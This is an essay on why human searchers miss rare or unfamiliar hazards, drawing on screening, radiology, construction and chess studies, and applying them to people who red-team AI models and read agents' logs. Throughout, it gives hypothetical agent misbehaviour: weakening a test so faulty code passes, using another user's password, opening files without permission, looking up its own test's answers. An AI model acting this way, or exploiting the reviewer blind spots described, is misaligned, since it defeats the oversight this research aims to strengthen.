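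In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that later studies found that lowering prevalence alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between medium prevalence (around 50%) and low prevalence (usually 2–5%). At low prevalence, people were much less willing to report a target, with their response criterion shifting by 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not clearly different from zero.

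To illustrate such a shift, suppose that at 50% prevalence a searcher misses 10% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless cases. With the same sensitivity, a criterion that made her more reluctant to report a target could give her a miss rate of 35% and a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. If 10 bags in 1,000 contain a weapon, the first criterion produces 1 miss and 99 false alarms, and the second produces 3 or 4 misses and about 15 false alarms. She makes far fewer errors in total with the second criterion, but she misses more weapons, which is the more serious error.

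Searchers also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking work in which people looked at fewer of the objects in each display as targets became rarer. Lowering the threshold for reporting a target cannot help them catch objects they haven't looked at.

Professionals show the effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 experiment in which newly trained airport screeners searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected them better in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. Across the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, radiologists and security officers did not reliably differ from novices in how far their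 criterion moved.

The pooled figure may be too high. Smaller experiments tended to show larger shifts, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had enough data to include.

Feedback also affects the criterion, which moved further in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the effect can vanish or even reverse. Song and Wolfe found that people watching for road hazards became more reluctant to report them when they were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time, they start to count milder cases as members of a category that has become rare. People who read agents' logs seldom learn right away whether a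 log they passed was harmless, so miss rates from laboratory experiments with constant feedback may overstate how often they miss hazards.

Causes other than the criterion may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Caruso and colleagues also mention habitual key-presses. After answering "no" hundreds of times, a person may press the "no" key before they have finished looking. Someone who writes up findings in words does not have this problem.

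The searchers in these experiments all knew what the rare target was. So did players of the mobile game Airport Scanner, who search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players still found only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Because the game is not a controlled experiment, some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

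The game's results suggest that low prevalence can make testers miss some kinds of harm even while they find harmful output all day. Red-teamers provoke failures on purpose, so harms on their list may be common in what they read, but any one kind of unlisted harm could still be extremely rare.

Adding more examples of the listed harms would probably not help red-teamers notice unlisted ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes experiments in which people searched for rare letters. They missed fewer when the search included extra displays that contained known targets and were followed by feedback. But when they had two rare letters to find, T and O, the benefit for each depended on how often that letter had appeared in the extra displays. Practice at finding one did little to help people find the other, even though they knew about both.

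### Missing more after a first find

Finding one target makes people more likely to miss another in the same image. Radiologists named this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that someone who has found one abnormality is satisfied and stops looking. Researchers measure it by comparing how often people find the same abnormality when it is alone in an image and when the image also contains another. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* cites experiments by Kevin Berbaum and colleagues in which noticing one abnormality made radiologists less likely to notice others.

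After finding one thing, people miss others partly because they stop searching early, but also because those who continue search less well. In Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*, the psychologist Stephen Mitroff compares this to searching "with one hand tied behind your back". He adds that the first find primes the mind for more of the same, so a radiologist in "tumor mode" will spot another tumour and miss a broken bone.

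If priming works the same way in red-teaming, a tester who has just got a model to give banned chemical instructions will quickly notice more chemistry in the reply but be slow to notice that the model also invented a safety certificate. The tester also has a reason to stop looking, because the banned instructions are already enough to report.

Radiologists have some protection against this that testers may lack. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that radiologists' training covers incidental findings, and that they may have search strategies for catching problems outside the question they were asked. A radiologist learned years ago to look for broken bones, but a tester has no routine for going back to look for a hazard they were not trained to find.

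### Looking at hazards on building sites

Jeelani, Albert and Gambatese (2017) asked why misses like those in the previous section happen in their paper *Why Do Construction Hazards Remain Unrecognized at the Work Interface?* Jeelani and Albert later worked with Han to describe two lapses, stopping early and looking at welding fumes without reporting them. These lapses fit the last two steps of a search.

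The welding example involved only one person. In *Using Eye Tracking Technology to Evaluate Focal Attention Location*, Hardison, Sears and colleagues (2017) fitted 18 construction students with eye-tracking glasses and showed them three photographs: a skylight installation, the sawing of a concrete wall, and work on underground utilities. The students named hazards aloud, with no time limit, and recognized 49% of the hazards in the photographs.

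The researchers drew a boundary around each hazard and counted how many of the students' fixations, the points where their eyes came to rest, fell inside one. On average, 57–69% did, depending on the photograph. Students with a larger share of fixations on hazards did not reliably recognize more of them (the correlation was 0.137, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

This result is weaker than it seems, because 54 observations from 18 people could easily fail to reveal a moderate correlation. The measure also counts looks at all the hazards in a photograph together, so a student who glanced ten times at one open edge would score the same as one who glanced once at each of ten hazards. It therefore cannot show whether the students had looked at the hazards they missed.

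Other eye-tracking research does find that how people search a scene matters. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Neuroscience Tools Use in Construction Health and Safety* describes work in which longer searches and more widely spread attention were associated with better hazard recognition. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* adds that better performers spent less time on distractors. These findings are compatible with Hardison's, since someone can look across more of a scene without directing a larger share of their looks at hazards.

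It is hard to tell how much a long, wide search helps people recognize hazards, because people who know more kinds of hazard also have more places to check and take longer to check them. If their knowledge explains part of the correlation between search and recognition, telling people to look longer would help less than the correlation suggests.

How people need to look also depends on the hazard. According to *A Systematic Review of Eye-Tracking Studies of Construction Safety*, people should recognize electrical hazards by identifying objects, such as a damaged cable. For struck-by hazards, they need to find the object and then work out where it could swing or travel. A worker who has never learned about crane loads may see the hook but not think to follow its path to the people underneath.

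### From pictures to an agent's log

Logs differ from photographs in ways that affect every step of a search, so experiments on text are a better guide where they exist. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave four written radiology reports to 90 physicians, mainly from internal, emergency and family medicine, who had three minutes to read each one. The physicians had to describe any abnormalities, grade their severity and propose a next step. One report contained an out-of-place sentence in the middle of a passage about the bones.

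For 44 of the physicians, the sentence was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them marked or mentioned it. The other 46 got a sentence about normal pupils, which does not belong in a report on a chest and abdomen scan, and only 22% of them marked or mentioned it. The researchers assigned the two versions at random, so the difference must come from the sentences. People who knew about the experiment found the inserted text easily when they looked for it.

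Probably more than 22% of the physicians noticed the sentence about normal pupils. They were asked for abnormalities, so some may have seen it and left it out. The experiment also used only one sentence of each kind, and both were harmless. Still, it suggests that an error written in the ordinary language of a document is easier to miss than an outlandish one. In a log, a model insulting the customer would correspond to the *Doctor Who* line, while an agent opening a file it has no permission to read would produce a line much like the hundreds before it.

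Noticing the sentence led to little action. Of the 43 physicians who noticed either version, only one wrote that they would contact the radiology department. Another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face. Log readers may likewise find something odd amusing and read on, especially if their form has no category for it.

People who find one error in a text can also miss others. Wolfe and colleagues cite an eye-movement study of proofreading by Barach and colleagues (2021), which found this effect, called satisfaction of search, in people looking for several errors. Wolfe and colleagues also expect low prevalence to make proofreaders miss typing errors, because most words are correct and readers want to finish. This prediction comes from their model, which is based mainly on experiments with pictures.

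The rest of the comparison with logs is inference. Readers can't use colour and shape to find their way through plain text as they would with a scan, but they do skip, filter and search for keywords when logs are long. The keyword search that Dubois and colleagues first used to find refusals selected what to look at, as a radiologist's attention to small white circles does, and had the same weakness. A reader who opens only the passages a filter has flagged won't see an unlisted hazard elsewhere, however carefully they read.

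People who stop searching early may miss more in a log than in an image. A radiologist who has found a tumour still has the rest of the image in view, but when a reader finds an obvious case of cheating at step 200 of a 3,000-step log, the remaining 2,800 steps are off the screen.

On the other hand, a log reader can reread a passage as often as necessary, unlike someone who has five seconds to notice a shape crossing a display. The extra time should help readers who would recognize the hazard after a proper look, but less so if they would look at an unauthorized file access for a minute and still consider it ordinary work.

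Wolfe and colleagues recommend a second reader because many misses happen by chance, so one person may notice an item that another overlooked. If two readers each independently miss 30% of the instances of a listed harm, both will miss only 9%. But if both learned from the same list and neither has a reason to question the file access, the second reader will probably miss it too.

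## What familiarity and experience do to recognition

Someone who has read agents' logs for years might question an unauthorized file access that two newcomers with the same list let pass. The same person might also have seen so many odd file accesses come to nothing that this one no longer registers. People would put both outcomes down to familiarity, but the word covers four different things:

- years in the trade, such as ten years as an electrician
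- knowledge of a particular site or system, such as how one model usually words a refusal
- earlier sight of a particular hazard, such as having once caught an agent editing its own test
- repeated exposure without harm, such as a thousand reversing alarms and no collision

Knowing a system or a hazard should help a person see what is wrong, but exposure without harm teaches them that there is nothing to look for. A long career brings both knowledge and harmless exposure, which may be one reason comparisons by years of experience give mixed results.

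### Years in the trade

Perlman and colleagues found no link between experience and hazard recognition, but with 61 people a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Other results suggest a benefit. In Bahn's study, mining recruits with six to ten years in the industry scored above the average for all recruits. In an eye-tracking experiment with 27 construction workers and 35 photographs, both work experience and past injuries were associated with better detection.

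Comparisons with safety professionals are harder to interpret because experts set the standard in most tests of this kind. In *Hazard Recognition and Risk Perception Skills among Union Electricians*, the experts who set the standard were also judged by it, so they were bound to outperform the electricians.

None of these studies shows that experience widens the range of hazards people find. Every crew in the fatal-four study did worse outside the four categories, but crew averages mix veterans with newcomers and could hide a modest effect of experience.

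Experience doesn't clearly improve judgement of risk either. The journeymen's ratings of how dangerous each scene was did not match the experts'. Perlman and colleagues found that superintendents rated risks differently from most formal assessment methods, but either the superintendents or the methods could have been wrong.

One explanation for these weak results is that years of work provide little feedback. Albert and colleagues point out that construction workers rarely hear how well they recognize hazards. They usually learn that they missed one when somebody gets hurt, and injuries are much rarer than near misses, so a person can miss the same hazard every day for 20 years.

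The tests may also underrate long-serving workers. A worker looking at a photograph of an unfamiliar site can't use what they know about their own site, such as whether there was a barrier by the lift shaft yesterday.

### Repeated exposure without harm

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly without consequence. It is hard to observe on a real construction site because it builds up over a long time, so Kim, Anderson and Ahn produced it in virtual reality for *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment* (2021).

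Researchers asked 32 students to clean a virtual road with a real broom, whose movements appeared in the simulation. For up to 20 minutes, a sweeping machine repeatedly drove up behind each student with its alarm beeping, then backed away when it got close. An eye tracker in the headset recorded whether the student looked at the machine on each approach. The researchers defined the checking rate as the share of approaches on which a student looked.

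All the students had watched a safety video and been told to pay attention to approaching equipment, but they still let the machine come closer and closer before they looked. If a student ignored more than 11 approaches, the machine stopped backing away and ran the student over, unless the student dodged it. A truck could also hit them after about 15 minutes.

In the first session, 24 of the 32 participants had an accident. Their average checking rate rose from 38% in that session to 70% when they returned a week later. The rate for the eight who had avoided an accident went from 71% to 78%, a change that could be due to chance.

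Having an accident probably made students look more often, but the experiment can't show by how much because the researchers did not choose at random who had one. The students who had accidents were mostly those who had checked least, and people with unusually low scores tend to score higher the next time anyway. These students had also learned that this particular machine could hit them. Even so, 10 of the 24 had another accident in the second session, compared with six of the eight who had avoided one in the first.

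Students who had been through an accident said afterwards that they had stopped looking because the vehicles seemed to be moving normally and posed no threat. Their conclusion was reasonable because the vehicle had backed away every time before, and it was correct until the vehicle changed its behaviour.

Kim, Grégoire and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual accident curb risk habituation in workers by restoring sensory responses*, repeated the task with 31 experienced construction workers, 20 of whom had the virtual accident. A week later, the checking rate of those 20 had risen by 50 to 74 percentage points (95% confidence interval), while the rate of the other 11 had hardly changed.

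The researchers also recorded brain activity as 19 workers listened to an alarm and a matched control sound. Before the training, the response about 0.6 seconds after the sound was weaker for the alarm than for the control. After the second session, the difference had disappeared. The researchers interpreted this as a restored response to the warning, but two other time windows showed no reliable change. Only three of the 19 workers had escaped the accident, too few to separate the effect of the accident from the effect of hearing the sounds again.

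Later the group followed workers back to live highway work zones. Texas A&M University's *Can virtual reality and AI help construction workers avoid accidents?* (2026) reports that the workers spent more time looking towards traffic after virtual training, but gives no figure. Kim, Yan and colleagues found in *Road Construction Workers' Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness* that road workers prone to boredom paid less attention to the alarms, which is worrying for a job like reading logs.

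Computer security warnings are the nearest case in software. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at such warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further after that. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed.

Less brain activity does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, since people may recognize a warning at a glance and still obey it. Researchers tested decisions directly in a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who downloaded apps to their own phones. The students were to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and all had passed a quiz on these rules. At the start they refused 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%,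 while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

At the end, these students still rated their concern about the four permissions at an average of 6 on a seven-point scale, so they had not forgotten what was dangerous. But nothing bad had happened to anyone who installed a forbidden app, so some students may have read the warnings and decided they were false alarms.

Emotion may fade along with attention. *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (2025) reports that people in virtual reality took more risk as the opportunities repeated. This increase was correlated with a decline in their anxiety and excitement, but the correlation doesn't establish that the decline caused it.

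In the roadwork and warning experiments, people knew what the hazard was, so the results concern attention to known hazards and bear only indirectly on untrained ones. Kim and colleagues cite work from 1966 in which a new or different stimulus revived a response that had faded. If that holds for reading, a person who has grown used to routine log entries should still notice a hazard that looks very different from them, and should be most likely to miss one that looks similar.

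### Fixation on a familiar solution

Experienced people can also miss something because they have already found a good answer. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. In Abraham Luchins's water-jug experiments, people first solved five puzzles with one method. They then got a puzzle on which that method failed but a simpler one worked, and 64% could not solve it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the practice puzzles.

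In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They gave players unlimited time to find the shortest win in a position that contained both a "smothered mate", a famous pattern that wins in five moves, and a less familiar checkmate in three. Players who missed the three-move checkmate then saw nearly the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version.

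| Players | Number | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not shown | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | not shown | 0% |

Every chess player who missed the shorter win could find it once the familiar one was no longer available. When the familiar win was available, candidate masters did no better than average players did without it, even though the two groups were three standard deviations apart in skill. Twelve other experts who looked at both solutions underestimated the effect, guessing that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

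All the players had said they were looking for a shorter solution. Those who failed to find one looked for about as long as those who succeeded, usually under ten seconds. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet use eye movements from a new group of candidate masters to explain these failures. While these players believed they were searching for alternatives, their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate.

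Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, confirmed that the familiar solution draws players' attention. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. The risk therefore arises when the first answer is good enough to keep.

Suppose an agent reports that all its tests pass, and the log shows that it changed a test file. A reader who has seen many agents repair outdated tests will likely assume that this one did the same, and will usually be right. Nothing prompts the reader to check whether this agent weakened the test so that its faulty code would pass.

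The strongest chess players did not show the effect, although there were only six of them. When Bilalić and colleagues gave the first position to several players below candidate master, all of them missed the short win too. The results therefore don't show that expertise blinds people and novices see clearly. A novice has no favourite pattern to fixate on, but may not be able to find the alternative. Unlike chess players, who know what a checkmate is, a tester may also have no concept of the hazard in front of them.

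### Testers who follow one model through its versions

Nobody appears to have run experiments like these on AI testers, so their implications for testers are inference.

Suppose a tester has worked on three successive versions of a coding agent, all of which retried failed commands with slightly different settings. The retries were untidy but harmless. The fourth version also retries failed commands, but once does so with another user's password. The tester has seen hundreds of retries and has a name for them, so this one is easy to skim past in the log. But the tester is also one of the few people who know that earlier versions never used other users' passwords, so they could recognize the change.

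Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on how the tester reads. A tester who asks "is this normal?" will accept the retry. But knowing both versions helps a tester who compares the new version's actions with the old version's, and that tester can find the password without having thought of stolen credentials as a kind of hazard.

The kinds of familiarity also build up at different speeds. Kim's students let the machine get closer within one session of at most 20 minutes, and the brain's response to a security warning fell at the second exposure. Learning how a model normally behaves across many kinds of task presumably takes weeks or months. Many of the practitioners whom Ren and colleagues interviewed were new to red-teaming, so a team could easily have testers who are already used to a model's quirks but have not yet learned much about how it normally behaves across tasks.

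### Rotating staff

Moving testers to a different model every few months probably won't prevent habituation for long. If people tune out within one session, they will do so again long before the next move. Shorter interruptions may help more. In the app experiment, students were more likely to refuse a forbidden app after at least a day without warnings. Varying the order and layout of the logs might also help, as varying the warnings did, though nobody has tried it on log readers.

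Rotating red-teamers makes more sense when the problem is that a team has settled on an explanation for a behavior and stopped questioning it. A newcomer is not used to dismissing the behavior as something the agent "always does", and will ask why it happens. This advantage can disappear if the handover includes a list of known quirks to ignore.

When red-teamers are rotated out, the team loses people who know what normal looks like. Dubois and colleagues found the refusals in their logs because low scores had surprised them, and a team with no expectation would have had no reason to look. Newcomers will also flag many harmless things because they haven't seen them before.

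It is easy to underestimate how many false reports a newcomer can add. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 logs, 10 contain a hazard. A veteran reports 5 of the 10 and 5% of the harmless logs, while a newcomer reports 6 of the 10 and 40% of the harmless logs. The newcomer finds more of the hazards but is much worse at telling them from harmless logs (a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 1.6 for the veteran). Replacing the veteran with the newcomer would catch one more hazard and add about 350 false reports to investigate.

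A team would probably do better to keep the veteran and add the newcomer. The newcomer reads a sample of logs before any briefing and writes down whatever seems strange. The veteran then says which items are normal for this model and points to earlier logs that prove it. This way, somebody has to check the claim that the model "always does that", and the team keeps its memory of earlier versions.

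Whether this works is an open question, but it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could plant hazards in the logs of a new version of a model and give the same logs to two groups of equally experienced testers, one that had worked on the previous version and one that had worked on a different model. A difference in sensitivity between the groups would show whether knowing the system had helped or hurt.

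## Whether training carries over to new kinds of hazard

Practice makes people better at finding the hazards they practise on. Transfer is the effect of training on cases that differ from those used in training. The construction crews' hit rates, 57% inside the fatal-four categories and 18% outside them, are weak evidence about transfer because no researcher controlled what each worker had learned. Researchers who study airport baggage screening do control this, by teaching people to find certain weapons in X-ray images of luggage and then testing them on different weapons.

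### New examples of a trained kind

The least demanding test is a new example of a known kind of hazard, such as an unfamiliar knife for someone who has practised on other knives. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) asked 16 young adults to search for knives in images of cluttered bags. Each of the five sessions had 300 images, 60 of which contained a knife. Each person looked for the same four knives in the first four sessions and for four different-looking ones in the fifth.

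People found 71% of the knives in the first session and 80% in the fourth. This fell to 76% when the knives changed, so people kept a little over half of their gain. False alarms stayed at 4–5%.

Eye tracking showed that practice made people better at recognizing a knife after looking at it. Their recognition rate rose from 77% to 89% with practice, then fell to 85% with the new knives. People looked at the knife in about two-thirds of the bags that had one, and practice did not change this.

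Kramer later said of the experiment, "There wasn't a lot of transfer" (Innovations Report, *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*). The paper describes the recognition skills as "largely generalized", which fits the numbers better. But the experiment was an easy test of transfer, because every target was a knife and the researchers warned participants that the knives would look different.

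University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) describes experiments by J. David Smith and colleagues in which the same targets reappeared from time to time. Detection improved as the targets recurred, then fell sharply when new members of the same categories replaced them. This happened with both abstract shapes and X-rays of knives, guns and scissors.

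The same pattern had already appeared in British aviation security. Screeners' scores rose steadily while the same test images were reused, and dropped when new images replaced them. Airports use such images in a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags to train screeners and measure how many weapons they catch. If the library of pictures never changes, the scores will overstate how well screeners would find a real weapon. The US Transportation Security Administration responded by enlarging its libraries.

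Despite the drop, people kept some of what they had learned. In Smith's experiments, they still did 6–14% better on the new targets than they had at the start, according to *Preparing for Novelty with Diverse Training* (Brunstein and Gonzalez, 2011).

Smith, Redford and colleagues (2005), in *Visual search and the collapse of categorization*, found that people who had learned categories of dot patterns one pattern at a time had "enormous difficulty" finding members of those categories in a display of several patterns. Hélie, Turner and Cousineau (2018), in *Can Categorical Knowledge Be Used in Visual Search?*, suspected that this was because it is hard to say in words what makes a dot pattern belong to a category. They taught people categories of striped discs. Adding more discs to the display made little difference when people could state the rule for a category, but it lowered their accuracy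 when they had to go by overall impression. Schmidt, Ford and colleagues (2025), in *Two separate category learning systems govern categorical search*, note that more than a decade of research shows that categories can guide a search.

If this holds for text as well as discs, AI testers should find it easier to apply their training to harms with a clear rule, such as an agent using somebody else's password, than to harms that readers mostly judge by impression, such as a manipulative tone.

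### Training on one kind or on several

*Diversity during training enhances detection of novel stimuli* (Gonzalez and Madhavan, 2010) tested whether people could find dangerous objects from categories they had not practised on.

To choose the objects, the researchers asked eight people to arrange 40 pictures of potentially dangerous items on a screen by the complexity of their shape and colour. Most of the pictures fell into five clusters: knives, guns, scissors, glass objects and metal tools. The remaining items became the new objects for the test, and included pointed objects, pieces of wire, and things that might cut but had no particular shape.

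The researchers then assigned 36 students at random to three groups of 12. On the first day, two groups searched 400 bags for weapons, with four seconds per bag and feedback after each one. Half the bags contained a weapon. Before every 100 bags, the students memorized five weapons to look for. For one group, all the weapons came from a single category, such as knives, while the other group had one weapon from each of the five categories. The third group had no training.

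On the second day, everyone searched 100 bags for the new objects. The researchers asked the students only to use their best judgement to find anything that might be dangerous, and did not show them the objects, mention that they were new, or give feedback.

| Training | Weapons found in training | New objects found | False alarms in the test | Approximate d′ in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 85% | 35% | 28% | 0.20 |
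| Five categories | 72% | 69% | 11% | 1.72 |
| None | no training | 30% | 20% | 0.32 |

The students who trained on a single category did best in training but no better on the new objects than students with no training. Those who trained on five categories found new objects almost as often as the weapons they had practised on. Gonzalez and Madhavan take this as support for the diversity-of-training hypothesis, the idea that practice on varied categories prepares people better for unfamiliar ones.

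The d′ values are approximate because they come from the group averages, and averaging each student's own d′ would give somewhat different results. The values also understate what students could do, because a hit required clicking on the dangerous object itself. A student who clicked at random would usually miss it, so even a d′ near zero may reflect some ability to pick out the right object.

The paper's statistics also contain an error. Degrees of freedom depend on the number of people in a comparison, and two groups of 12 should give 22. The article's uncorrected proof gives 22 for one comparison but 46 and 34 for the other two. It gives 57 for the test across all three groups, but 36 people should give 33. Either the groups were not the size the article states or the analysis counted some people more than once. A gap of more than 30 percentage points would probably remain after a correction,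 but the reported significance levels deserve little weight.

It is less clear why varied training helped. The students may have formed a broader idea of what a dangerous object looks like. Or they may have remembered a wider range of weapons, so each new object was more likely to resemble one of them.

Students who had trained only on knives clicked on more harmless objects in the test than either of the other groups. They seem to have been looking for other dangers without knowing how to recognize them, because if they had still been waiting for knives, they should have clicked on very little.

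### Fewer examples, learned well

Brunstein and Gonzalez then tried to separate the effect of category variety from that of the number of examples. They assigned 72 students to six groups of 12 and tested everyone on finding the same five tools, which they had not seen before. In training, some students searched for knives, some for other tools, and some for a mixture of knives, guns, scissors and sharp glass. Half of each set trained on five items and half on 20.

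| Training | Number of items | d′ in training | d′ on new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several other categories | 5 | 2.99 | 1.98 |
| Knives only | 5 | 2.96 | 1.00 |
| Tools only | 5 | 2.99 | 0.65 |
| Several other categories | 20 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| Knives only | 20 | 1.63 | 0.30 |
| Tools only | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Students who had trained on several categories again did best, even though tools were not among those categories. Students who had practised on tools did no better than those who had practised on knives.

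Training on more items made the results worse, contrary to the researchers' expectations. This is probably because every group searched 400 bags, however many items it had to learn. Students with five items looked for the same five throughout, so each item appeared about 40 times. Students with 20 items got a new set of five after every 100 bags and saw each item only about 10 times. They were much worse at finding even the items they were practising on, so they had less skill to carry over.

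The experiment therefore doesn't show that a wide range of examples is bad for people who have time to learn them. Brunstein and Gonzalez cite work by Ulrike Hahn and colleagues in which people learned to sort drawings of flowers. More varied examples made the categories harder to learn, but afterwards people were better at classifying unusual flowers.

Brunstein and Gonzalez attribute the poor result for students who trained on tools to the difficulty of the category. The tools looked strange in X-ray images, and people in a pilot study struggled to name them. They would call something "another knife" but never "another tool". This could explain why students who trained on 20 tools learned so little, but those who trained on five learned them as well as other students learned knives, and still did badly on new tools. They seem to have memorized the five tools without learning what other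 tools would look like.

The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether narrow training was better than none. Students also received feedback during the test, whereas Gonzalez and Madhavan had withheld it, so some may have learned about tools as they went along.

Both experiments show that judging a course by how well people do at the end of it can be misleading. The narrow course looked better by 13 percentage points in Gonzalez and Madhavan's experiment, and the five-item courses all looked equally good in Brunstein and Gonzalez's. The difference showed up only when people were tested on unfamiliar objects.

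### How new the new objects were

The two experiments came from the same laboratory and used very similar tasks, so they are not independent confirmations. The participants were mostly students with about an hour of training. Professional screeners have far more practice, and many European airports test applicants' visual abilities before hiring them, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. A benefit that appears after an hour of training could shrink or grow over a career.

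Half of the bags in the experiments contained a weapon, so the results do not cover screening where weapons are rare. Nobody has shown that varied training still helps after a screener has passed hundreds of harmless bags in a row.

The new objects were also recognizable as threats. Students who had never practised on spikes knew that a spike can hurt someone, and they had been told to look for dangerous things. They had to spot an unfamiliar member of a very broad category that they already understood.

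The comparable case in AI testing might be a tester who has trained on fraud, threats and dangerous instructions and then sees an agent delete a customer's records. The tester has never practised on deletions but will know that this is harmful as soon as they notice it. An agent that looks up the answers to its own test is harder to recognize as a hazard, because the tester may see only a correct answer. We can learn little about such hazards from the baggage experiments.

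Practice also seems to stop helping when the new targets have too little in common with the old ones. Brunstein and Gonzalez describe experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. People who often searched for common tools became better at finding rare ones, even though the tools ranged from pliers to axes. But frequent practice on one category did not help people find rare members of an unrelated category. Similarly, in the later experiments with rare letters, practice on T did little to help people find O.

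It is hard to tell in advance which hazards are related closely enough for training on one to help with another. Practice on guns and broken glass, which look nothing alike, helped students find dangerous tools in baggage. Similarly, practice on several kinds of unauthorized action might help AI testers recognize another kind. This is a guess from the baggage results, because nobody has measured which harms AI testers treat as similar.

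### Learning what is harmless

No one appears to have repeated the diversity experiments with human participants since 2020. McDonald, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse experience leads to improved adaptation*, found that varied experience helped a simulated learner adapt to new situations in a simple grid world. The simulation follows a theory of learning that Gonzalez helped develop and had already used to explain the baggage results. The result shows that the theory is consistent with the hypothesis, but adds no evidence about people.

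*Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest recent experiment with people. The researchers reasoned that screeners cannot learn every possible weapon but can learn what ordinary luggage looks like. They randomly divided 60 novices into three groups of 20. Each person sorted 196 X-ray images of single objects into named categories and received feedback. One group saw only threats, such as firearms, grenades and power tools, another saw only safe items, and the third saw an equal mix of the two.

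Everyone then judged 168 bags as safe or dangerous. Each bag held six objects, and half of the bags contained one threat. None of these threats had appeared in training. People who had trained on threats had seen other examples from the same categories, while those who had trained only on safe items had not seen those categories in training.

The novices who had never trained on a threat were nevertheless better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than those who had trained only on threats. Some safe items from their training reappeared in the test, so the researchers checked the bags that contained at most one of them. On those bags, the average d′ was 1.34 for people who had trained on safe items and 0.81 for those who had trained on threats. The group that trained on both also did better than the group that trained only on threats.

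The researchers also gave the groups different instructions, telling the safe-item group to treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous and the threat group to treat it as safe. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of what people knew from the effect of these instructions. The threat group had also never seen a safe item in X-ray colours, though safe items made up most of every test bag. Everyone already knew that guns and grenades are dangerous, so training on safe items did not have to teach them that.

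Seeing harmless objects does not seem to be enough to help people spot new kinds of dangerous object. In Gonzalez and Madhavan's experiment, the test used the same bags as the training, with different dangerous objects inside. The students who trained on one category had already looked at those bags for an hour but did no better than the untrained students. Sorting harmless objects by name, with feedback, may teach people more about them than passing over them in search of a knife.

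This fits the suggestion in the previous section that a tester who knows how a model normally behaves has an advantage with unfamiliar hazards. But unfamiliar hazards are easier to spot in luggage than in an agent's log, because a suitcase holds a limited range of things and an unknown weapon is a separate object among them. When the harm lies in a combination of normal steps, as with the doubled refund, a reader who had learned to recognize each step would find nothing unfamiliar.

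### Professional screeners

Long training does not remove the problem. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) gave 128 bag images to 31 certified security officers at an international airport, who had 2 to 26 years of experience. Half of the images contained a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or homemade bomb. Half of those items came from the officers' training software, and the rest were new recordings, such as one of an Asian combat knife.

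For half of the bags, the officers worked as they would at a checkpoint. For the other half, they were to call a bag harmless only if they could recognize every object in it as harmless. Ten officers hardly changed their behaviour in response, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. These are the averages for the other 21:

| Instruction | Trained items found | New items found | False alarms |
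|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 79% | 58% | 9% |
| Pass a bag only if every object is recognizably harmless | 90% | 71% | 25% |

In their usual work, the officers missed 21% of the trained items and 42% of the new ones. The stricter instruction helped them find more of both, but they raised nearly three times as many false alarms and still missed more new items than they had missed trained items when working as usual.

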